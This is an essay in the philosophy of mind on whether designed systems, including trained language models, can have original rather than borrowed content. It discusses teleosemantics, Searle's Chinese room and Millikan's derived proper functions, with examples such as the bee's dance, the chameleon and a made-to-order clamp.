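# Derived proper functions and borrowed meaning: can a designed system have content of its own?

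## What it means for content to be borrowed or original

In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about icebergs has it, but an iceberg does not. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give this example in *Intentionality* and report that many philosophers have thought words, pictures and maps are about things only because creatures with minds make and use them. On that view, their intentionality is borrowed, and philosophers call it derived intentionality. Original intentionality does not come from any other intentionality, and human thoughts are the standard candidates for it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything people design could also have it, and the question has become more practical now that computer systems answer questions in fluent English.

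Anything that is about something can be wrong about it. A road map may show a street running down to the river when the real street stops at a fence. A frog may snap at an inedible pellet that an experimenter has tossed past it. A chatbot may say that Napoleon was exiled to Elba in 1815, when the year was 1814. Each of these is an error by some standard, and that standard must have a source.

The map gets its content from its makers and readers, who share a convention that a black line stands for a street and want the lines to match the streets. If the same lines were printed on wallpaper, no street could make them wrong. The frog has no conventions or readers, so if its snap is an error at all, the standard must lie in something about frogs, perhaps in what their eyes and tongues are for. The chatbot's answer is harder to classify. It is in English, and English speakers settled what its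 words mean before anyone built the machine. But the machine also passed through inner states on its way to that sentence, and nobody agreed on what those states mean. The sentence is false, but that does not settle whether the inner states can also be wrong about Napoleon.

### Content and misrepresentation

The word "intentionality" misleadingly suggests intending. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that an intention to finish an article is one of many mental states that are about something, and has no special place among them. The needle of a gas gauge is about the fuel in the tank, even though it has no intentions.

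The content of a state or sign is what it represents as being so. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains content through truth conditions, which divide the ways the world might be into those that would make a representation true and those that would make it false. "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" is true if he did and false if he did not. Maps and perceptions also have truth conditions, though dense ones that are hard to put into words.

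A word's content is more than the things it refers to. In an example Speaks adapts from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, "Dolly is a renate" (an animal with kidneys) and "Dolly is a cordate" (an animal with a heart) attribute different properties to Dolly, even though exactly the same animals are renates and cordates. "Zeus" also has a content, although it refers to nothing.

A state or sign misrepresents when its content is false. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The crumpled paper is the target, the thing the person's inner state is aimed at on this occasion, and the state's content is *cat*. The error is the mismatch between target and content, so the state must still have the content *cat* even when paper causes it. Many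 philosophers go further and hold that nothing represents unless it could misrepresent. If they are right, a theory that leaves no room for error has not explained content.

### Why correlation cannot supply the standard

A simple theory fails this test. Spots on the face go with measles, and expanding metal goes with a rise in temperature, so perhaps a state represents whatever it reliably goes with. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the strictest version of this relation the name "indication". A state R indicates a condition C when, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is exactly one:

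P(C | R) = 1

Suppose a short circuit rings a doorbell when nobody is at the door. The ring does not indicate a visitor, since it could do so only if there were one. In Dretske's treatment of the case, as Feser (2010) reports it, the ring means in this natural sense only that current is flowing in the circuit, which is true. By the standard of indication, nothing has gone wrong. But the person who went to the door has reason to complain, because the bell is supposed to ring for visitors. The probability does not capture this purpose.

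Requiring only a high correlation, instead of a perfect one, does not explain how a ring can be an error. Suppose that ninety-five of a hundred rings follow a push of the button and five follow a short circuit. One might say that the ring means *push*, because the correlation is high, and count the other five as errors. But all hundred rings correlate with *push or short circuit*, and if the ring means that, all of them were correct. The correlations give no reason to prefer the looser fit to the perfect one.

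Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. It also arises for causal theories, for the same reason. If a person's *cat* state represents whatever causes it, then once crumpled paper triggers it, the state represents crumpled paper as well as cats, and the person has made no mistake.

Dretske also has a more whimsical doorbell example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In a neighbourhood where only people press the button, a ring indicates that a person is at the door. If manufacturers start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels will press them too, and a ring will no longer indicate a person, even though the bell's job has not changed.

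### What a thing does and what it is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both effects are regular, and doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright tried to state the difference in two conditions. The function of X is Z if Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Pumping meets both conditions, since hearts pump blood and hearts exist today because ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so kept those ancestors alive. The noise is also a consequence of the heart's being there, but it did not help bring about later hearts.

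Wright's formula gives the wrong result in some cases. A heart too damaged to pump fails his first condition, so it would have no function, whereas we want to say that it has a function it cannot perform. The formula also makes conducting electricity the function of a man's grip on an electrified pole, because the current running through him prevents him from letting go. Wright conceded this objection.

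Many later theorists avoid both difficulties by appealing to selection. They hold that a thing's function is, roughly, what earlier things of its type were selected for doing. A pineal gland therefore has the function of secreting melatonin even when it cannot secrete any. Ruth Millikan calls a function of this historical kind a proper function.

A function of this kind also need not be what usually happens. Papineau observes that nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, yet fertilizing an egg is still what they are for. Such a function sets a standard that still applies when failure is frequent, which correlation could not do.

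Robert Cummins identifies a part's function with its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. Biologists do analyse organisms this way, and defenders of the historical account accept the practice. But they object that a broken part contributes nothing, so on Cummins's account alone it is hard to see what the part is failing to do. Some of his allies answer that biology needs no natural notion of malfunction, and others that malfunction is a departure from what is statistically typical. The statistical answer has trouble with sperm, because most of them never fertilise an egg even though that is their function.

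### Content from function

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by what the state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, is for. Papineau illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. In his scheme, a consumer, here the monkey that hears the call, responds to a representation with behaviour that serves an end such as survival. The representation's content is whatever condition ensures that the behaviour achieves that end. Looking up helps when there is an eagle, so the call that prompts it means *eagle*. It would still mean *eagle* if most calls were false alarms set off by clouds and aeroplanes, because looking up at clouds wastes effort and did nothing to preserve the practice.

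On this scheme, the state that makes a frog snap at a pellet is false, because snapping feeds the frog only when the target is food. But a theorist who considers what the frog's eye responds to, and ignores what the frog needs to eat, will give the state the content *small dark moving thing*. The pellet fits that description, so on that reading the frog made no mistake. Both descriptions fit the history of selection, since ancestral frogs caught their food by snapping at small dark moving things. Teleosemantics therefore explains how error is possible more easily than it determines whether a particular case is an error.

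Feser, who defends an Aristotelian view of nature, thinks there is a deeper problem with materialists' talk of natural functions. He argues that if they mean it figuratively, it can't explain anything, and if they mean it literally, they bring back the purposes in nature that modern science rejected. The appeal to selection is a fair reply to half of this. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is ordinary causal history and requires no purpose in nature. Selection is a weaker reply to the question of why the function should be *food* and not *small dark moving thing*, so Feser's objection keeps some force there.

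### The regress

This effort is necessary because, as Papineau explains, not everything can borrow its content. The sentence about Elvis has its truth condition because English speakers understand it in a certain way, and on the most natural reading, to understand it that way is to connect it with the thought that Elvis once visited Paris. That thought has a truth condition too. If it got this from a further thought that interprets it, the further thought would also need an interpreter, and so on without end. Each thought would have content only if the next one did, and the series would have no source of content. So if anything has content, something has content that does not come from the content of something else.

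One can dispute the step from sentences to thoughts. Speaks reports widespread, though far from universal, agreement that the intentionality of language somehow derives from that of mental states. Paul Grice made the best-known attempt to show how, arguing that what a speaker means depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Critics answer that people use language without any such intention in private thought and in apparently normal conversation. Even if the critics are right and language does not depend on thought in this way, this only moves the regress, because linguistic meaning would then need an origin of its own.

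Philosophers disagree much more about what stops the regress. Franz Brentano, who revived the notion of intentionality in the nineteenth century, is often read as holding that nothing non-intentional explains it. Many philosophers think that conscious states represent the world by their nature. Papineau disagrees because he thinks that states with the same conscious character could have represented something else or nothing at all, a claim he defends elsewhere. He proposes to keep interpretation but change what it consists in. The monkey that looks up has interpreted the call by acting on it, and no further thought is needed.

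More radically, Dennett and Haugeland deny that the intentionality of mental representations is original in a way that distinguishes it from the intentionality of sentences and maps. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to Dennett, argues that his case fails for the contents of thoughts.

The regress argument gives no reason to think that only conscious beings, or only living ones, have original content. Original content can also have an explanation. A frog's inner state may owe its content entirely to natural selection and still count as original, because natural selection has no thoughts from which the frog could borrow.

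### Designed systems that also learn

A machine that answers questions seems at first to have only borrowed content. Dennett and Haugeland describe someone who loads an encyclopedia into a computer and turns its index into a question-answering system. Naive users might think they had met another mind, but the system is still a tool, and what its answers are about is a by-product of how people use it. Giving the machine goals, as in a chess program that tries to beat its opponent, seems to change nothing, since the goals also come from people. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument. They are right, because it gives no reason why a thing that starts out with its makers' purposes could not come to have content by some other route.

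Training may be a way for a language model to acquire content of its own. Companies build these models for particular purposes, but their engineers do not write in the answers as the compilers of an encyclopedia do. In pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings so that the model gets better at predicting text. In fine-tuning, examples, ratings or rewards drive further adjustments until the model behaves as its makers want. Settings survive because of what they did earlier in training, which resembles how hearts came to have the function of pumping.

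For a teleosemanticist, the resemblance matters only if the selection is non-intentional. The function of a computer's trackpad is to move the cursor because designers and users intend it to, and a function that rests on intentions cannot ground original content. The selection need not take evolutionary time, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals that rely on learning, conditioning or competition within the brain.

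It is unclear whether training gives a system borrowed or original content. People choose the objective, the data and the ratings, and those choices have content that the system might borrow. But nobody chose the particular inner states that training kept, and in most cases nobody could have described them beforehand. A dog trainer also chooses the rewards, yet few people would conclude that the dog's expectations of dinner merely borrow their content from the trainer. The comparison is imperfect because the dog already had expectations of its own before training.

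The cases start with John Searle's argument that programs have only borrowed meaning, then move through a bee's dance, a fuel gauge and a vending machine to trained networks and chatbots' sentences. In each case, the question is what fixes the standard of correctness, and whether that standard depends on content that someone already had.

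## Searle's Chinese room and the claim that programs have only borrowed meaning

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the American philosopher John Searle used examples about thirst to distinguish three kinds of talk about intentionality. Someone who says "I am thirsty" after drinking nothing all day reports a desire for water that she really has. Searle called the intentionality of that desire intrinsic. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A gardener who says his lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively about grass that would soak up water. Searle called this as-if intentionality, but he did not think it was really a kind of intentionality, because the lawn wants nothing.

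People often say that an automatic door knows when to open. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that we naturally lend our intentionality to tools because they are extensions of our purposes. But he rejected the claim by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought a theory with that result could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He later added that everything obeys the laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following a rule, which means that without a distinction between real and as-if intentionality, everything in the universe would have a mind.

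This is a good reason to draw the line somewhere, but it does not settle which side a frog's or a chatbot's inner states belong on.

### Original content and intrinsic content

"Original" and "intrinsic" mean different things, though many writers use them interchangeably. "Original" concerns where content came from, while "intrinsic" means that the content does not depend on anyone's interpreting it. Kriegel is discussing origins in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* when he describes the view that intentionality enters the world with a certain kind of conscious experience, and that things without such experience can then receive it.

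A state's content could be intrinsic without being original. If a hypnotist makes a man believe that his house is on fire, the hypnotist's thoughts produce the belief and explain why it is about a fire and not a flood. But the man does believe it, whatever anyone else takes him to believe.

A state could also be original without being intrinsic. Some philosophers hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that an ideal interpreter would best make sense of by attributing that belief. On this view, a castaway's belief that rain is coming is not intrinsic, because it depends on how such an interpreter would read her. But it is original, because there is no actual interpreter on the island and nobody passed the content on to her.

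In his most quoted remark about computers, Searle writes that whatever intentionality they appear to have is solely in the minds of "those who program them and those ...". This conflates the question of where the content came from, which concerns the programmers, with the question of whether it needs an interpreter now, which concerns the users. A machine might owe its content to its programmers and still keep it when no one uses the machine any longer.

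### The room

Searle's immediate target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story does not mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for testing hypotheses about the mind.

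Searle then imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and cannot even be sure of telling Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with symbols in another. He follows the rules, identifying symbols only by their shapes, to work out which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program, and what he hands back the answers.

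After a while the man in the room follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his Chinese answers look exactly like a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he has everything that a program gives a computer, so the program cannot be enough for understanding.

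Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reduced the argument to a few lines:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not sufficient for it.
4. So no program is sufficient by itself for a mind.

The room supports the third premise, which Searle also considered a simple logical truth. Another example supports it too. A shepherd counts sheep using a set of marks and some rules for adding them. A banker could use the same marks and rules to count coins. Nothing in the rules favours sheep over coins, so the rules alone cannot make the marks about either, and something else must determine what they are about. In the shepherd's case it is the shepherd, but the example does not show that only a person could do this.

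According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's argument is aimed at functionalism as well as Schank's program. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not the neurons or transistors that play that role. The argument especially challenges the version that treats minds as information-processing systems.

### The systems reply

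Searle had already tried the example on AI researchers, and in the paper he answers six of their replies. One, which he heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system does not understand Chinese either.

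That last step does not follow. A man's immune system can tell a virus from his own cells, though he cannot. Something inside a person may be able to do what the person can't, and understanding Chinese might be an example. Ned Block made a similar criticism. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III* present it as the claim that the man is an English-understanding system who unknowingly implements a Chinese-understanding system.

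Searle anticipates this move. The English subsystem in the man, he says, knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also thinks the reply proves too much. If a program with the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. He complains that his critics insist, without argument, that the system understands.

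Searle is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason, apart from the quality of the answers, to think that the system understands Chinese. But his critics don't need one to block his argument, because the man's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence about whether a system he implements understands it. The premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics therefore has to rest on considerations like the shepherd's marks, which do not depend on what it is like to be in the room.

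### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to let it see and arms and legs to let it act. Searle first points out that they tacitly concede his main claim by adding causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself and the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out make the motors move the robot's legs, but nobody has told him this. He follows the rules as before, without seeing what the camera records or intending the legs to move.

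The concession is real, but the thought experiment adds little to it. Searle assumes that if the robot's connections with the world gave the symbols meaning, the man handling them would know that meaning. Yet people can see even though no neuron in the optic nerve knows where its signals come from. If content depends on how a system's states are connected with the world, it does not matter whether one component knows about those connections.

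The robot reply has another weakness, which Searle does not mention. A camera makes the robot's symbols correlate with things in front of it, but, as with the doorbell, correlation alone cannot make any of them wrong. A symbol can be wrong only if it has a function, such as registering cats.

### Does a computer compute by itself?

By 1990 Searle thought he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by assuming that a computer at least contains symbols. Alan Turing defined a computing machine in terms of 0s and 1s on a tape, but a home computer contains only physical states, such as voltages, that we can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle notes that philosophers had described computers made of water pipes, of trained pigeons, or of cats, mice and cheese. Nobody says that you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a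 computer only needs states to which someone can assign the right symbols.

If a system runs a program whenever its physical states share the program's structure, then anything can be a computer. On this definition, Searle claims, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He admits that a stricter definition, which required the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. Preston explains that Searle considered a separate argument more fundamental, which is that even a well-made computer computes only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols. In the same way, a natural object might have the shape of a chair, but it would not function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one.

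Searle later went further than his 1980 Chinese room argument, which claimed that symbols do not fix their own meanings. He now claimed that physics does not fix whether there are any symbols. On this view, a person who works out that 2 + 2 = 4 is really adding, whereas a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that we interpret as adding.

Searle had earlier remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. A natural reply is that some simulations are the real thing, and the calculator is an example, since a simulated sum is a sum. But if Searle was right in 1990, the calculator's result is a sum only for the people who interpret it as one.

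Searle also concluded that a program can explain what a computer does but not what a brain does. He accepts that we can explain a computer's response to a keystroke by saying which text editor it was running, since people programmed the machine and the explanation refers indirectly to their intentions. Nobody programmed the brain, so he thinks that citing a program there explains nothing beyond what the neurons already explain. According to *Consciousness and Language*, a review of his later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued similarly that information is relative to an observer and cannot be a cause.

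The 1990 argument seems less secure than the Chinese room argument. A chip's states cause one another in a regular order whether or not anyone is watching, but Searle replies that this pattern becomes a computation only when somebody gives the states a computational role. A role may have other sources, though. Searle himself says that hearts intrinsically pump blood. If hearts were also *for* pumping blood before there were any anatomists, then perhaps a state can be for representing something without an observer's help. He could answer that a heart merely moves blood, and that calling this its function adds our point of view, as it does with the chair. The disagreement is then about whether natural selection gives things functions or only effects that interest us, and the Chinese room has no bearing on that.

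### Biological naturalism

Searle called his position biological naturalism, the view that brain processes cause mental states and that mental states are features of the brain, as real as digestion. This view underlies his answer to researchers who proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle asks us to imagine a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answers come out, but Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the order of the firings but not their power to produce intentional states.

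Searle says that machines can obviously think, because we are such machines. An artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and one built on other chemical principles might as well. Martians might have minds although their brains are made of different stuff. He thinks which materials could produce a mind is an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Even a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that can be correctly described as running a program, since we fit many such descriptions ourselves. He denies that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program.

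Searle requires a thinking machine to have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he does not say which powers those are. This leaves artificial minds possible, but we can't use the requirement to find out whether a particular machine has one. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle was looking in the wrong place for what gives thoughts their meaning. Fodor could easily see how a thought's causal connection with a tree might help to make it a thought about a tree, but not how its being made of hydrocarbons could.

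John Haugeland attacked Searle's notion of the right causal powers with a thought experiment. Suppose someone coats the neurons of a Chinese-speaking woman so that they can no longer stimulate one another. A tiny demon who knows no Chinese watches which neurons would have fired and stimulates them himself. The woman goes on speaking perfect Chinese, but by Searle's reasoning she should no longer understand it, because the demon has taken over from her neurons. One could tell the same story about any causal power, and Haugeland concluded that the special powers Searle invoked have no real connection with the powers of physical things. Searle could accept that the woman has stopped understanding, but he would then have to explain what she lost.

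### The program as it runs

If Searle's premises are true, nothing has content solely because it runs a certain program, however good the program's answers. That is enough to refute strong AI as he defines it. But a machine running a program may still have content for some other reason. On Searle's own account, brains run programs and have content for another reason. To conclude that a computer's intentionality is entirely in the minds of its programmers and users, he needs the further premise that nothing else about the computer could give it content. He offers little argument for this premise beyond saying that water pipes, stones and toilet paper are the wrong kind of stuff, and that a formal program has no causal power except to produce its own next stage when the machine is running.

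Searle's argument is limited because it considers the program only as it runs, never how it came to be. The man in the room receives a finished rulebook. There could be two identical rulebooks, one written by a scholar of Chinese and the other produced by many thousands of small random changes to an earlier book, where an automatic procedure kept a change only if it led to better answers. The man would behave the same way with either book and understand just as little. But the rules in the second book are there because of what they did in earlier versions, and for a historical theorist this is the kind of fact that can give a thing a function, and so make it possible for the thing to fail at that function.

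A dent left in sand by a falling rock can match a footprint grain for grain, but it is not a footprint because no foot made it. If content depends on history in the same way, two identical books could differ in content, odd as that may seem. We cannot tell from the Chinese room whether it does, because Searle's description of the case leaves out the past.

Philosophers who accept the Chinese room argument can still look for content in machines. Fred Dretske, for example, conceded Searle's basic point, as *Robot Intentionality III* reports, but still held that original intentionality is neither rare nor special. Dennett instead rejected the contrast between original and derived intentionality that Searle relies on.

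In 1990 Searle argued that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious. This further principle would exclude the second rulebook. If it is true, no history of selection is sufficient for content, in a rulebook or in a frog. But it is an additional premise that the Chinese room does not support, and anyone who explains a frog's inner states by their function has already rejected it.

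## A bee's dance and a made-to-order tool: Millikan's derived proper functions

The rulebook that grew out of many small changes has a past that could give its rules a function. But some things, such as a tool a blacksmith makes for a job nobody has faced before, have a purpose as soon as they exist. If functions come from history, where does the new tool get its function? The American philosopher Ruth Millikan has given the most elaborate answer. She starts with things that have a long line of ancestors, then explains how they pass functions on to things without ancestors.

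### Direct proper functions

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition that covers two kinds of function. A thing has a direct function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and exists partly because they did. It has a derived function if its producer has that function and normally performs it by making things of that sort.

For Millikan, one thing is a copy of another if natural laws made it resemble the original, so that a difference in the original would have led to a matching difference in the copy. Photocopies and genes are copies in this sense. Hearts are not, because a child's heart does not form from the pattern of a parent's heart. But Millikan still treats hearts as a family with ancestors, because copied genes produce them by doing what those genes are for.

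Her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, states the definition more exactly. Simplified a little, a thing *m* with a feature C has F as a direct proper function if:

1. some of *m*'s ancestors did F;
2. partly because C helps to bring about F, having C went together with doing F, in a group that included those ancestors and other things without C;
3. this correlation is part of the explanation of why *m* exists.

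The comparison with things that lack C brings in competition. Millikan points out in *Biofunctions* that without competition, every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function. Clouds lead to rain, which leads through rivers and evaporation to more clouds. But making rain is not a function of clouds, because no type of cloud outcompeted others by making rain.

None of the three conditions requires *m* to be able to do F, so a deaf ear keeps its function, like the pineal gland that secretes no melatonin. A healthy ear can also fail, for instance in a chamber without air. Millikan handles this case with what she calls a Normal explanation, with a capital N. This is the least detailed explanation of how a thing's ancestors performed their function, and it derives their success from their structure, the conditions that held at the time, and natural laws. The Normal explanation of hearing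 includes air, so air is a Normal condition for hearing, and would be even if most ears spent their time in a vacuum.

### A chameleon on a brown branch

An adding machine may return 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next. Millikan remarks that it is doing the same thing each time, because it always produces the sum of the numbers entered. She thinks many biological functions are like this. Her best-known example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. The example assumes that the mechanism is for camouflage, though chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another.

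The function of a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism is to match the animal's skin to whatever it is sitting on, rather than to produce any particular colour. Earlier mechanisms of this type survived because they produced that match, in different colours at different times. Millikan calls this a relational proper function because it is a function to produce something that stands in a given relation to something else. Some animals achieve the same match by moving to a background that suits them.

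Suppose a chameleon climbs onto a brown branch. The branch is now what Millikan calls the adaptor, the thing to which the pigment mechanism's product has to be related. Given this branch, the mechanism's adapted proper function is to turn the skin brown, and that function ends when the chameleon moves to a green leaf. The resulting brown skin is an adapted device only because the mechanism produced it in response to the branch. If a child painted the chameleon brown, the paint might match the branch just as well, but it would not be an adapted device of the pigment mechanism.

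The mechanism also has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators by colouring its skin. Once the skin is brown, the brown colour is for hiding the chameleon, and this is its derived proper function.

A chameleon on a turquoise beach towel might turn a colour that no chameleon has turned before, so natural selection could not have favoured that colour. But as Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain in *Millikan and Her Critics*, a skin pattern can have a derived function even if no chameleon has displayed it before, because natural selection favoured the mechanism that matches the skin to its background.

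### A dance that no bee has danced before

A honey bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance, and other workers follow the dance and then fly off to find the nectar. In most species, an angle in the dance corresponds by a fixed rule to the angle between the nectar and the sun as seen from the hive. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, breaks down the functions of the bee's dance-producing mechanism into a series:

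| Step | Function in general | Function when the nectar lies to the southeast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce a dance that corresponds to the place of the nectar | Produce this particular dance |
| 2 | Make other bees fly towards the nectar | Make them fly southeast |
| 3 | Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar |

Once the bee is dancing, the mechanism has completed step 1, and the dance acquires the remaining functions. Its derived proper functions are to make other bees fly southeast and, by doing so, to bring in nectar.

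Roloff reconstructs Millikan's general definition in three conditions. Call the producer *m* and its product *m\**, and let F1 be the function of making such a product. Then *m\** has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. *m* has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. *m* performs F2 by first performing F1;
3. *m* produced *m\** in a way that approximates, "in some undefined degree", to a Normal explanation of how *m* performs F1.

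The second condition prevents products from acquiring unrelated functions of their producers. Blood carries both oxygen and hormones, but it does not do one by means of the other. If a producer has two functions like these, what it makes in performing one does not acquire the other.

The third condition is loose because a product must be able to have a function even when something went wrong in producing it. Roloff gives beliefs as an example. If every belief came about in exactly the way that explains past successes, every belief would be true, and Millikan wants to leave room for false ones.

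A forager may find nectar in a direction where no bee in its lineage has found it before, and so perform a dance that none of them has performed. Millikan considers the objection that such a dance has no ancestors and so cannot have been selected for anything. She answers that this describes the dance too narrowly. All the dances of a species, when they work, make workers fly in a direction that depends on the form of the dance according to one fixed rule, and that rule also covers directions in which no bee has ever flown.

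For the same reason, a new dance can be false. On Millikan's theory, the content of the dance depends mainly on the bees that follow it. As Ryder and colleagues explain, the dance represents the condition that must hold, according to the rule, for the followers to reach nectar the way past followers did. The followers also need oxygen, but differences between dances do not correspond to differences in oxygen, so the dance does not represent it.

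Suppose an experimenter uses a mirror to mislead a forager about the position of the sun. The nectar is in the southeast, but she performs a dance that no bee has performed before, and that corresponds by the rule to a place in the southwest. The dance is false because there is no nectar there. It would be false even if a strong wind happened to blow the workers off course and into the nectar, because the rule comes from how dances guided bees in the past, not from what would help the bees today.

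This dance has two conflicting functions. Because the nectar is in the southeast, the mechanism's function on this occasion was to send the workers southeast. But because of the dance's form, the dance's function is to send them southwest. Workers who fly southwest respond to the dance correctly but bring back no nectar.

### A clamp made to order

In Millikan's account of tools, an intention plays the role of the pigment mechanism. She holds that intentions have proper functions that match their contents. The function of an intention to visit Lisbon, for example, is to bring about that visit.

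Suppose a cabinetmaker has to glue two boards together at an odd angle. No clamp in the shops will hold them, so she draws a new kind of clamp and a blacksmith makes it to her order. Her intention has the functions of getting the clamp made and getting the boards held while the glue dries, and she means to achieve the second by achieving the first. The clamp also came about in roughly the way that intentions have usually produced what people intended. All three of Roloff's conditions therefore hold, and holding boards is a derived proper function of the clamp even though it is the first of its kind.

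If the blacksmith made the clamp to earn his fee, then earning the fee is also one of its derived functions. Capraru similarly observes in *Teleological functional explanations* that a bridge may be for creating trade from the public authorities' point of view, and for winning votes from that of some politicians. But if the blacksmith also intends to watch a football match that evening, the clamp is not for that, because making it is not a step towards watching the match.

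Suppose the blacksmith attaches a jaw so crookedly that the clamp cannot close. Its function is still to hold boards, because the third condition requires only that he made it in roughly the usual way. This is why we would call it a bad clamp, and why its failure is a malfunction. A well-made clamp that slips because the boards are oily also fails, but it does not malfunction. Roloff makes the same distinction between a broken coffee machine and a working one with no coffee in it.

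The definition is loosely worded, so if the blacksmith misreads the drawing and produces a door handle, it is unclear whether the handle is a very bad clamp or not a clamp at all. Such cases are rare with clamps. But the longer and stranger the process from intention to product, the less definite the theory is about what function the intention gives the product.

### A screwdriver with two histories

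Someone at a tool company intends its screwdrivers to turn screws, so each one has a derived function. But a mass-produced screwdriver also has a direct function. Manufacturers copied its shape from earlier screwdrivers because those turned screws, so it would still have the function of turning screws even if everyone at the factory believed they were making paint stirrers.

These two functions can conflict. A trade school might order screwdrivers that follow the standard pattern but have soft steel tips, so that they slip and show apprentices the damage a worn tool does. These screwdrivers inherit the function of turning screws from their ancestors, but the school's intention gives them the function of failing to turn screws. When one slips, it fails at the first function and performs the second. Nothing in Millikan's theory makes either one the real function.

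*Artifacts and Their Functions* (2018) argues that makers' intentions do not determine function, because what people copy can differ from what makers intend. It reports that Edison expected people to use the phonograph for dictation, talking books for the blind and the last words of the dying, and that he added music almost as an afterthought. Cars still have a socket that was originally for a cigarette lighter and now mostly serves as a power outlet. The essay adds that transferring a maker's goals to an inanimate object would take something like magic.

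For Millikan, saying that the clamp is for holding boards describes how it came to exist, just as saying that a letter is from Paris describes its origin, not something inside it. She therefore does not need the magic. She also does not have to choose between Edison's intentions and what happened later. The first phonographs had dictation as a derived function. Companies copied later ones because earlier ones had played music, so playing music was a direct function of the later ones.

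Searle treated screwdrivers as he treated chairs. According to *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, he held that functions are never intrinsic to objects. Millikan could agree that a screwdriver's function depends on people. But Searle ends the explanation with people and their purposes, whereas Millikan thinks those purposes have a function for the same kind of reason as the clamp does.

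### Two meanings of "derived"

Natural selection favoured general capacities rather than specific intentions, such as the intention to hold two particular boards at an odd angle. What those capacities produce depends on what happens to a person. Millikan (2021) describes people as born with capacities to develop concepts from their individual experience, and then to form beliefs and desires with those concepts.

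The sea otter is a simpler example. A pup learns what to eat from its mother, and Millikan says this learning mechanism has the function of producing a disposition to eat whatever the mother eats. A pup whose mother eats sea urchins acquires a state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins, while one whose mother eats abalones acquires a state for collecting abalones. Roloff suggests that people may have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they have just encountered. A student who hears about democracy for the first time would then acquire a concept with the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies.

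On this theory, human concepts, beliefs and intentions have derived proper functions, yet human thoughts are the standard examples of original content. Millikan must therefore mean something different by "derived" than Searle does. Searle calls a thing's intentionality derived when people give the thing its aboutness by making, using or interpreting it. Millikan calls a thing's function derived when its producer has a further function to perform by means of it. The producer may be a mind or a pigment mechanism, and the product need not be about anything.

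| Thing | Where its derived function comes from | Does it have content? |
|---|---|---|
| A chameleon's brown skin | The pigment mechanism | No |
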